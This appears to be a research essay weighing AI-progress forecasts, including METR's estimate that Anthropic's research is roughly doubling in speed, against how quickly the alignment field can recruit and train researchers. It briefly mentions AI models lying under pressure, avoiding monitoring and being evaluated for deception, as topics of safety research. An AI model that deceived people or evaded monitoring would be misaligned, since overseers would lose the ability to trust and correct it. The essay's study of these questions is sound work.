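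Other forecasters have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the AI Digest's survey for 2025. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative, and by November the newest models were finishing tasks that take a person about a work week.

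Longer-range predictions are harder to grade. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main claims, with three on track, four still undecided, and one clearly wrong, that open-source models would fade. Kokotajlo has a better-known success in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier blog post. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, himself a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes the post as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

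These records support some trust in the general direction of the forecasts but very little in the exact year. The recruiting argument depends most on claims about what happens once AI does most of the research, and nobody has been able to test those claims yet.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The November revisions depend heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

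METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR put the speed-up at "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

That range is wide enough to change a recruiting plan. If a milestone is three years away at the old pace, it is 28 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months at twice and 12 months at three times. Assuming no further acceleration, a recruit who needs two years of training could contribute before the milestone only in the slowest of these three cases.

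When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. With the 1.9 estimate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project used. With 1.4, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a speed-up of 1.3 would be roughly in line with his forecast.

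Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, confirms that the redactions cover the reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people with access had to make a judgement.

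The public data allow other explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. Writing before the METR assessment, Todd thought in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a larger model was a more likely cause than more productive researchers, because Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Progress has also accelerated before for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

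Mowshowitz replies that the public models alone could reasonably be read as showing a single jump, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Dprkay's version still includes a substantial acceleration, so the disagreement is more about its size and cause than about whether it happened.

Cotra estimates how large an uplift it would take for AI to double the pace of overall progress:

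1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need chips. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, labour must grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so a factor of two to three becomes a factor of four to nine.
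3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. That brings the present figure to perhaps 10.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because METR (2026), in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

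METR had good reason to distrust self-reports. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) summarises a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over tasks when allowed to use AI, yet believed that AI was making them faster. Sceptics still cite the trial, but it tested tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August. The following February, METR (2026) explained that the results were unreliable, partly because more developers were refusing to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers were running several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a useful measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

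In a later survey, published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, around the time when AI was slowing down the developers in the trial. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast suggests that the survey respondents exaggerated somewhat.

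A calculation from July starts from the amount of code instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer produces eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the standard formula that METR (2026) used gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If half the code added nothing, the uplift would be 4^0.5, or 2.

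The strongest contrary evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

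A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term refers to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, which is much less than AI improving itself unaided. Both statements could be true if AI does a lot of the work but something else, such as the supply of chips, determines how fast progress goes. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on measurements and the later remark wasn't accompanied by any. Google's experience doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, since one company may be getting more from its models than another, but it does make it unsafe to assume that Anthropic's acceleration is typical of the industry.

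An acceleration at one company also doesn't show how far the process will go. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to see full automation of AI research soon as much more likely, but an intelligence explosion afterwards as only moderately more likely. Davidson thinks that doubling progress through extra labour shows that a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't prevent a speed-up at the start. The shortage could still stop one later, and some better algorithms may emerge only when companies train larger models.

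### From coding to everything else

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) accepts the main finding but thinks it's unclear how well the finding applies to messier work, because much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers. An early example of the difference came when METR gave an AI agent some of the tasks from the 2025 trial. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review.

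In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

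Some forecasters have raised similar doubts. FutureSearch, a company that co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Six months later, in an article archived on Longterm Wiki, it quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on what was holding coding agents back: "Actually making it work." Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so this objection is now much weaker for coding. It may still hold for choosing research directions, since METR's staff found the models' ideas for new evaluations useless as recently as November.

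The forecasters' best reply is that AI research is unusually easy to check. A company can measure whether a new training method produces a better model, and it can run thousands of small experiments to make up for poor judgement about which to try. AI could therefore automate much of AI research while remaining mediocre at work such as history or management. This reply is persuasive for AC but less so for SAR, which requires AI to match the research taste of the best people. It doesn't show that AI would be equally good at alignment research, where it is often hard to know what counts as success.

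Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. According to Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), when the median forecast for "powerful AI" is only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the time until that date. She once defined full automation of AI research as the point when a company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. An easier milestone is AI making any progress without people. No major industry has met even this lower standard of automation. Farm machinery, for example, would grow nothing on its own.

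Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She asks readers to imagine that by 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make each calendar year. Someone who answers "one and a half" and someone who answers "ten" have very different expectations of the 2030s, even if they agree on when AGI will arrive.

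Cotra traces the difference to how far back each side looks. Economists tend to start from the past 150 years or so of steady growth, so another acceleration would seem unprecedented to them. People who expect an explosion look back thousands of years, over which growth rose from a small fraction of 1% to its modern rate, so they see steady growth as the exception. Neither period contains a technology that could replace researchers, so history can't settle the matter, but the different starting points explain why the same benchmark results persuade only one side.

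The view that AI will change the economy slowly is a weaker objection to recruiting alignment researchers than it seems, because the dangers that concern these researchers could begin inside a company that has automated its research, long before the effects show up in national statistics. Slow progress in the physical world would still help, because an uncontrolled AI could do less harm and people would have longer to respond.

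### Who makes the forecasts

People who think powerful AI is close are more likely to make a career of forecasting it, so specialists will lean towards early dates even if each of them reasons well. They also read one another's drafts. In her analysis of the METR assessment, Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a METR researcher for comments, and most of the forecasts she compares with her own come from the same people, so their agreement adds little evidence.

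The same selection also favours people with expertise. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research institute RAND. Outsiders with excellent records in other fields have recently underestimated AI progress by more than these insiders have. The AI Futures Project also published later dates in December 2025, which a group interested only in raising the alarm would have had little reason to do.

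Companies have reasons to understate how much AI speeds up their research as well as to hype it. Reporting a speedup can impress investors, but it can also bring a company closer to limits in its own safety policy. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its policy. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just under two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In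 this case, the public statement made the acceleration look smaller than the private evidence did.

If 2028 arrives without anything like SAR, journalists and officials may remember the failed forecast and ignore the next warning, even if it is correct. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In January 2026, after news outlets misreported its change of dates, the AI Futures Project published a correction explaining that it had never been confident of AGI in 2027 (summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*). Putting the year in the title *AI 2027* made the misunderstanding likely. The November update runs the same risk, because its title says the intelligence explosion looks set for 2027 "after all", while its text gives probabilities and assumes that nobody slows development.

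Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would sometimes lose the public's trust. Events they give a 60% chance will fail to happen four times in ten, and most of the public won't remember the 60%. Their best defence is that staying silent could do far more harm if the event does happen. That is a good reason to publish the probability, but not to present it as a certainty. Mowshowitz concludes from this that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year.

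If advanced AI arrives later than forecast, recruiting researchers will still have been more useful than most urgent measures, because someone who trains in 2027 will still be a trained researcher in 2035. The people who stand to lose most from a wrong forecast are those who abandon a degree, spend their savings or exhaust themselves because they believe there is no time left.

### How much precision recruitment needs

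Deciding whether to recruit people requires only a rough idea of whether they will have time to do useful work, not a date for powerful AI. The forecasters' medians differ, but for some kinds of training they agree on whether recruits will have that time. The table uses the August forecasts to show the chance that AC will not yet have arrived when someone who starts training in December 2026 finishes.

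| Length of training | Useful from | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | June 2027 | 50–90% | 50–90% | 90% |
| Two years | December 2028 | 10–50% | About 50% | 50–90% |
| Five years | December 2031 | Under 10% | 10–50% | 10–50% |

All three gave at least even odds that a six-month recruit would finish in time, and all three thought that a five-year doctorate probably would not. Their disagreement matters mainly for training that takes between one and three years, and the November update narrowed it. If SAR is more likely than not in 2027, AC is too, so each of the three must now put the chance that a two-year recruit finishes in time below 50%, unless development slows. A sceptic who expects AC in the 2030s would be willing to fund all three kinds of training.

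Human researchers will still be useful for a while after a company reaches AC, so these figures somewhat understate what recruits could do. The figures also don't show how many people the field can train in six months, or how good those people would be.

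## How fast can the number of alignment researchers grow?

AI safety is a small field that seems to have grown by roughly a quarter each year. At that pace it takes about three years to double, and anyone who joins in the last year before a deadline will spend much of that year in training. Thousands of people apply to training programmes, and some employers have more money than they can spend on staff. The difficulty is turning applicants into researchers those employers would hire.

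### Counting the field

The most detailed recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with two half-time workers counted as one. About 600 did technical work and 500 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. A similar count by McAleese in 2022 found 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

McAleese used Google and an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many of their staff worked on AI safety. The technical list had 67 active organisations. The largest was the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, with 50 people. Anthropic had 40, METR 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

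These are guesses from public information, and some readers corrected them. McAleese estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI had 10 technical staff, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 people on the non-technical list worked on the risks from very advanced AI. The first reader also objected that the post measures employment at AI safety organisations. It misses many Chinese groups and academics who do the same research without using the label, and the reader expected these omissions to outweigh any overcounting.

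Definitions change the total even more. McAleese's technical list includes people who evaluate models, work on AI security or forecast AI progress. Excluding the organisations in those categories leaves a little under 500 people. This is closer to a count of alignment researchers, although it omits the AI Security Institute's alignment team and still includes the staff of some training programmes. A wider definition gives a much larger number. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* cites an estimate of "a few thousand people" working on major AI risks, not all of whom work on the danger of AI systems seeking power.

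Nobody seems to have published a reliable headcount for the field in 2026. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of writing on hiring and listed a current headcount among the things still missing. If the number of technical staff kept growing by 21% to 26% a year, it would be about 760 to 800 in December 2026.

McAleese got the lower of those rates by fitting a curve to the years from 2010 to 2025. The higher one follows from the doubling between 2022 and 2025. The fitted curve assumes that each organisation has had the same number of staff since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. The doubling probably overstates growth, since the later search may have found groups that existed in 2022 but were missed then. A rate of 25% is a reasonable round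 figure, give or take a few percentage points.

### What compound growth can deliver

A field of *N* people that grows by a fraction *g* each year has *N*(1 + *g*)^*t* people after *t* years. At 25% a year, a field of 1,000 people would grow to 1,250 after one year, about 1,950 after three and about 9,300 after ten. Most of the increase comes late because the same percentage applies to a larger field. A tenfold expansion takes a little over ten years at this rate. Expanding tenfold in three years would require growth of about 115% a year.

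Headcount flatters recruitment because of the onboarding lag. Suppose the field gains *R* people a year at a steady rate, with powerful AI *T* years away and a lag of *L* years. Contributions then range from *T* − *L* years of research for someone who joins immediately to none for someone who joins with *L* years left, so the average is half of *T* − *L*. Useful recruits keep joining for *T* − *L* years, so together they contribute

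*R*(*T* − *L*)² / 2

years of research. The table applies this to a field of 1,000 that gains 250 people a year.

| Years until powerful AI | Research-years from the existing 1,000 | From recruits, one-year lag | From recruits, two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 125 | 0 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1,125 | 500 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,125 | 8,000 |

With two years left, recruits who need a year of training add about 6% to the work existing researchers would do anyway. With ten years left, they double it, and the real increase would be larger because a growing field recruits more people each year.

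The squared term makes the result sensitive to the lag. In the four-year case, cutting the lag from two years to one raises the recruits' contribution from 500 research-years to 1,125. With a two-year lag, the field would have to recruit 2.25 times as many people to get the same result. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years should therefore care at least as much about how quickly people become useful as about how many join. This calculation treats all research-years as equally valuable, and it doesn't show that extra years would speed up progress on alignment.

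### From course to job

People often start in technical AI safety with an introductory course from an organisation such as BlueDot. Those who can program but know little machine learning may then attend ARENA, a four- to five-week bootcamp in London that publishes its whole curriculum for people who don't get a place.

The next step is a fellowship, in which a newcomer does a research project under an experienced mentor. The best known is MATS, which runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) also lists a 13-week programme at LASR Labs in London, a 10-week one at ERA in Cambridge, and the five-month Astra Fellowship in Berkeley. MATS fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months. After that they look for a job, start an organisation or find another temporary post.

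The programmes are short, but getting into one can take months. Applications for the MATS cohort that begins in January 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, so someone who decides in December 2026 to change careers has to wait for the summer cohort. If it runs from June to August, as the 2026 one did, this person will finish almost nine months after deciding, with about six of those months spent waiting. A six-month extension would last until about the end of February 2028, and a twelve-month one until the end of August 2028. LASR's next cohort also starts in June. Programmes that admitted people throughout the year could shorten the lag by several months without cutting any training.

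A doctorate takes much longer. A student who applies this winter would typically start in September 2027 and graduate about five years later. But doctoral students do research before they graduate, and a good one may produce something useful in the second year. Counting the whole degree as training time, as is common in arguments about short timelines, therefore overstates how long new researchers take to contribute.

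People who already do machine learning research can become alignment researchers fastest, since they mainly have to learn a new set of problems. Some programmes now cater for them, including the Anthropic Residency, which places established technical leaders for six weeks to six months. MATS also has a residency, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year to researchers who can pursue their own agenda for six months to two years, but it takes at most 30 people a year.

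The next table compares these routes for someone who decides in December 2026 to start alignment research. The fellowship lags follow from the programme dates above, but the six months for a change of topic and the two and a half years to a doctoral student's first useful paper are rough assumptions.

| Route | Onboarding lag | Research if AI arrives in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
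| Machine learning researcher changes topic | 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 9.5 years |
| Fellowship only | 9 months | 3 months | 2.25 years | 9.25 years |
| Fellowship and six-month extension | 15 months | None | 1.75 years | 8.75 years |
| Doctorate, counted from first useful paper | 2.5 years | None | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| Doctorate, counted from graduation | 5.75 years | None | None | 4.25 years |

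If AI is ten years away, someone who chooses a doctorate over a fellowship loses less than two years of research, on the more generous count. The doctorate may justify that loss, because it gives people long practice at choosing their own questions, the skill employers find hardest to hire for. If AI is three years away, a doctorate looks like a poor choice for anyone who could get into a fellowship.

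Mid-career moves are harder than the first row suggests for people whose experience is outside research. Experienced managers often know nothing about the field, and Zurek thinks moving into it from business as a senior operations manager can take an enormous amount of effort. University groups recruit many students cheaply, and Kairos, the organisation behind much of that work, had only three employees until recently. Several charities advise experienced professionals, but nobody has built anything on the same scale for them.

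The programmes' planning assumptions matter too. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 2033 was a decent central estimate for AGI, but stressed that earlier dates deserved a lot of attention. On that estimate, someone who finishes a MATS extension in 2028 has about five years to be useful. Kidd said the AI Futures Project's model at the time put AGI between 2030 and 2032, depending on the definition. But in the project's November 2026 update, its forecasters thought that, without a substantial slowdown, AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, in which case someone who finishes in 2028 is too late.

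### Why graduates don't add up to a headcount

Zurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, more than three times McAleese's count of everyone doing technical AI safety work a year earlier. MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. That 80% comes from earlier participants in one programme and may not hold for all 2026 graduates, so the two figures don't show that the field gained at least 1,600 people this year.

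If that were right, the technical field would have roughly tripled in a year. At growth of 21% to 26% a year, it would have gained roughly 130 to 165 people. The count certainly misses some researchers, but it would have to miss most of the field's recent growth to explain the difference.

Part of the answer is that MATS is unusual in being prestigious, full-time and carefully selective. According to Cognitive Revolution, it had 446 alumni around the beginning of 2026, after more than four years of operation. Most of 2026's graduates must therefore come from other programmes, about which much less is known. A separate tally of several technical and governance programmes also found a figure around 80%, but its author listed reasons to distrust that figure. Zurek doubts that the true share across all late-stage fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons it might be lower, especially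 for short or remote programmes.

The same person can also graduate more than once. ARENA exists partly to prepare people for research fellowships, and a fellow who finds no job may well take a second fellowship. Some graduates go back to a degree. Others take policy or operations jobs, which count as AI safety work but don't add to the number of technical researchers. People who leave the field are also subtracted from a headcount but stay in a programme's alumni total. McAleese's technical list includes three groups that closed in 2024, with 25 staff between them.

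A programme's effect on the size of the field also depends on what its fellows would have done without it. If a fellow would have joined Anthropic's safety team anyway, the fellowship may have made that person better at the job, but it didn't enlarge the field. MATS argued in a 2024 report that its effect on careers was substantial. Programmes that admit people with little prior commitment to AI safety probably lose more of them afterwards, but are also more likely to change what someone does.

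The remaining obstacle is hiring. MATS interviews with hiring managers found that organisations were short of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, so they looked for people who could work with little guidance, but a typical fellow has done one or two projects under close supervision. Coding agents have made it harder for juniors to get hired, since they can now do some of the work that organisations once gave juniors. By Kidd's account, the people in most demand have been "Iterators", who develop an existing research agenda through experiments. That is beginning to change as organisations grow and coding agents make the engineering easier.

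### Selection

Zurek finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. cleverhack gives mostly higher figures from a guide published in May: 3% to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which had more than 2,000 applications. The figures may differ because the two sources cover different programmes, and neither source is based on published data from all of them.

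Acceptance rates make an individual's chances look worse than they are, because people apply to more than one programme. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five programmes would have a 14% chance of getting into at least one. The chances aren't independent, since a strong applicant has a better chance at every programme, but an applicant's overall odds are still better than the acceptance rate at any single programme.

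A low acceptance rate means that the field isn't short of interested people, though many of the 97% who were rejected might not have made good researchers. If programmes with 2,000 places accepted 3% of applications, they would have received about 67,000. Even if each applicant applied to five programmes, that would be more than 13,000 people.

The programmes are probably rejecting some good applicants. Reviewers who face thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Programme staff are mostly sceptical of letting AI systems screen applications, except perhaps to remove obvious mismatches. Zurek suggests that programmes share the names of applicants who narrowly missed out, or let them go straight to the interview stage at other programmes. That would cost very little and could work within a single application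 cycle.

Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so they could produce more graduates immediately by lowering their standards. Whether they should depends on what happens to the extra people afterwards. If a weaker fellow takes up a mentor's afternoon each week and then can't find a job, the field loses the research the mentor could have done in that time. Filling the places with people rejected by mistake would be much better than filling them with the next names on the list, but the programmes can't easily tell the two apart.

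### Looking for people who are already trained

The field could grow faster by finding people with the right skills in other industries. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for them in consultancies that offer machine learning services. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which had about 3.27 million employees in total. Using keywords and language models to assess LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that these firms employed 1,121 people with strong technical research skills (80% interval 252 to 3,165).

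The central estimate is nearly twice McAleese's count of technical AI safety staff, but it's fragile. In tests on profiles that human reviewers had rated, the study's chosen method correctly rejected 92.6% of unsuitable people. Almost all of the 3.27 million employees in the full dataset are unsuitable, so the method on its own would wrongly accept about 240,000 of them. The estimate therefore depends on statistical corrections and on prior assumptions about how rare such researchers are. Applying the assumptions meant for consultancies to Anthropic gave an estimate of only nine machine learning researchers among its 2,000 employees.

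The work trial is more convincing, though very small. In the summer of 2025, Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside their list of consultancies. Twenty applied and eight took part. Each had three days to build a method for removing knowledge from a model in stages and fit it into an existing codebase. Three scored above 90% and received a recommendation, two received a conditional recommendation, and three failed. Two companies did the trial for free, and the others charged between $45 and $350 an hour.

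So some outside teams can start demanding technical work on AI safety within weeks, but two problems limit how much they would help. Even the highly competent firms preferred someone from outside the firm, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and direct the work. Hiring consultants would therefore add technical staff but take up more of the time of senior researchers, who are the hardest people to find. Small firms also often lacked spare staff, and large ones wanted contracts above a minimum size.

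The other limit is that AI may now do this kind of work itself. Schons and colleagues gave the same task to agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and all 16 runs scored between 30% and 40%. They concluded that good consultancies could do useful work that AI couldn't replace, which was fair for the models of 2025. By late 2026, the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, so a well-specified three-day coding task is a weak reason to hire a consultancy. The firms would have to outperform AI on work that is harder to specify, but they also wanted outside direction on that kind of work.

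### New organisations and government

McAleese's figures suggest that much of the field's growth has come from new organisations. The 30 founded since the start of 2023 had about 240 technical staff by September 2025, some 40% of the total. Some of these people had moved from older groups, so they weren't all additions to the field. But while the field depends this much on new organisations, its growth is limited by how quickly people can found and run them.

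Several incubators now help founders, and fellowships sometimes produce organisations too. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception and had 19 technical staff on McAleese's list, came out of MATS. Zurek guesses that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year and that only a handful of them achieve much, but there is no good data. Funders and incubators want founders with credibility in the field, which people usually earn through the same selective research programmes. This screens out good managers who aren't researchers.

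Existing organisations also have trouble growing because they lack people to handle recruitment, contracts and budgets. A vacancy for a head of operations can delay the hiring of several researchers. Such vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's requirements. Candidates tend to have either experience or a strong commitment to AI safety, but not both. Fellowships don't help much, because they mostly select for research ability.

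The AI Security Institute is the best example of an organisation that grew quickly. It was established in November 2023, and less than two years later McAleese counted 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff. The technical staff alone amounted to a sixth of the technical field's growth since 2022. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing leading technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies. Access to unreleased models and a public mission seem to have made up for some of the lower pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

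Even so, the AI Security Institute needs experienced people. Of the eight openings on an institute job board, three are for senior or lead roles and four are general invitations to express interest, including one for a research director. That open invitation suggests that the institute doesn't expect to find a research director by advertising a fixed vacancy for a few weeks, though it doesn't show that the institute has failed to fill any particular post.

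### When money doesn't help

METR's recruitment is the clearest evidence that funding isn't the only limit. In August 2026 it had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wanted to make the team many times larger, and said METR could raise the money but couldn't find enough suitable people. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, and wished the field were ten times as large.

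McAleese had counted 31 technical staff at METR eleven months earlier. If the two figures are comparable, METR grew by about 13%, well below the rate for the field, while demand for its work was rising fast. Barnes's account is also more believable because it runs against her interest, since the head of a charity would normally have reason to tell the press that it needs donations.

Money may still matter more than she suggests. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but it offers no shares, and shares can be worth far more than salary to an early employee of a successful AI company. A larger offer might persuade some of those employees to leave. But many of the best candidates already work on safety at AI companies, so hiring them would strengthen METR without adding anyone to the field. To add researchers, METR would have to attract people who now do other work, and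 high pay helps with that only if they can already do the job or learn it quickly.

New laws could make the competition worse. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual audits of AI companies' safety practices and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. Supporters of such audits worry that too few people are qualified to do them and that training more could take longer than legislators realise. A bill being prepared in Congress would allow for this by having the government do some of the auditing until independent organisations can take over.

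Chris Painter, METR's president, is more hopeful. He thinks firm rules or industry standards would persuade more company employees to join independent evaluators, and that the field could then expand very quickly. That is plausible for auditing, where a law creates steady demand and a recognised career. But alignment research could lose people to auditing at first, because those best able to judge whether a model is safe are often those who might find out how to make it safer.

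## Do more researchers produce faster alignment progress?

More researchers would probably speed up alignment research, but not in proportion to their number. Some steps must be done in order, and people working at the same time sometimes repeat each other's work. Based on rough figures from the economics of research, a field ten times as large might make progress 1.5 to 3 times as fast. That could still be worth a great deal if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

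### Parallel and serial work

Researchers can do much of alignment research in parallel. One team can test whether a model lies under pressure while another tests whether it tries to avoid monitoring, and neither needs the other's results. Most evaluations, experiments on existing models and engineering are like this.

Other work has to be done in sequence. A researcher testing whether a training method still works on a larger model has to wait for the results of the training run before designing the next experiment. Finding the right concepts is often slower still, because a researcher may have to work with a bad idea for years before seeing what is wrong with it.

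Even parallel research doesn't scale as easily as manufacturing. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a company with twice the workers and machines can at least make twice as many of the same products. But two research teams that make the same discovery produce little more than one team would.

### Two simple models

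Suppose that serial steps take up a share *s* of a project's calendar time, and that a team can divide the rest perfectly. With *n* times as many people, the project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *s*, the serial share of the work, is 0.2, a ten-year project contains two years of serial steps and eight years of work that people can share. Ten times as many people finish the shared work in 0.8 years, so the project takes 2.8 years and goes about 3.6 times as fast. The project can't take less than two years however many people join, so it can go at most five times as fast.

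Economists more often assume that the pace of progress is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ measures how well their efforts add up. With ten times the researchers, progress is ten times as fast if λ is 1, but only about 3.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The table gives the speed-up from each model.

| Number of researchers | Serial share of 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
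|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 10 times as many | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 times as many | 4.8 | 10 | 2.5 |

The economists' formula puts no limit on how fast progress can go as researchers are added, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. For alignment, such a limit matters less than the top row of the table, since the field takes about three years to double.

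In the economists' formula, one more researcher adds only λ times as much progress as the average existing one, which considerably shrinks the benefit of recruitment. For example, a field of 1,000 researchers might gain 250 a year, with four years left and a one-year onboarding lag. The recruits would add 28% to the field's research-years, but only about 13% to its progress if λ is 0.5, and about 5% if λ is 0.2.

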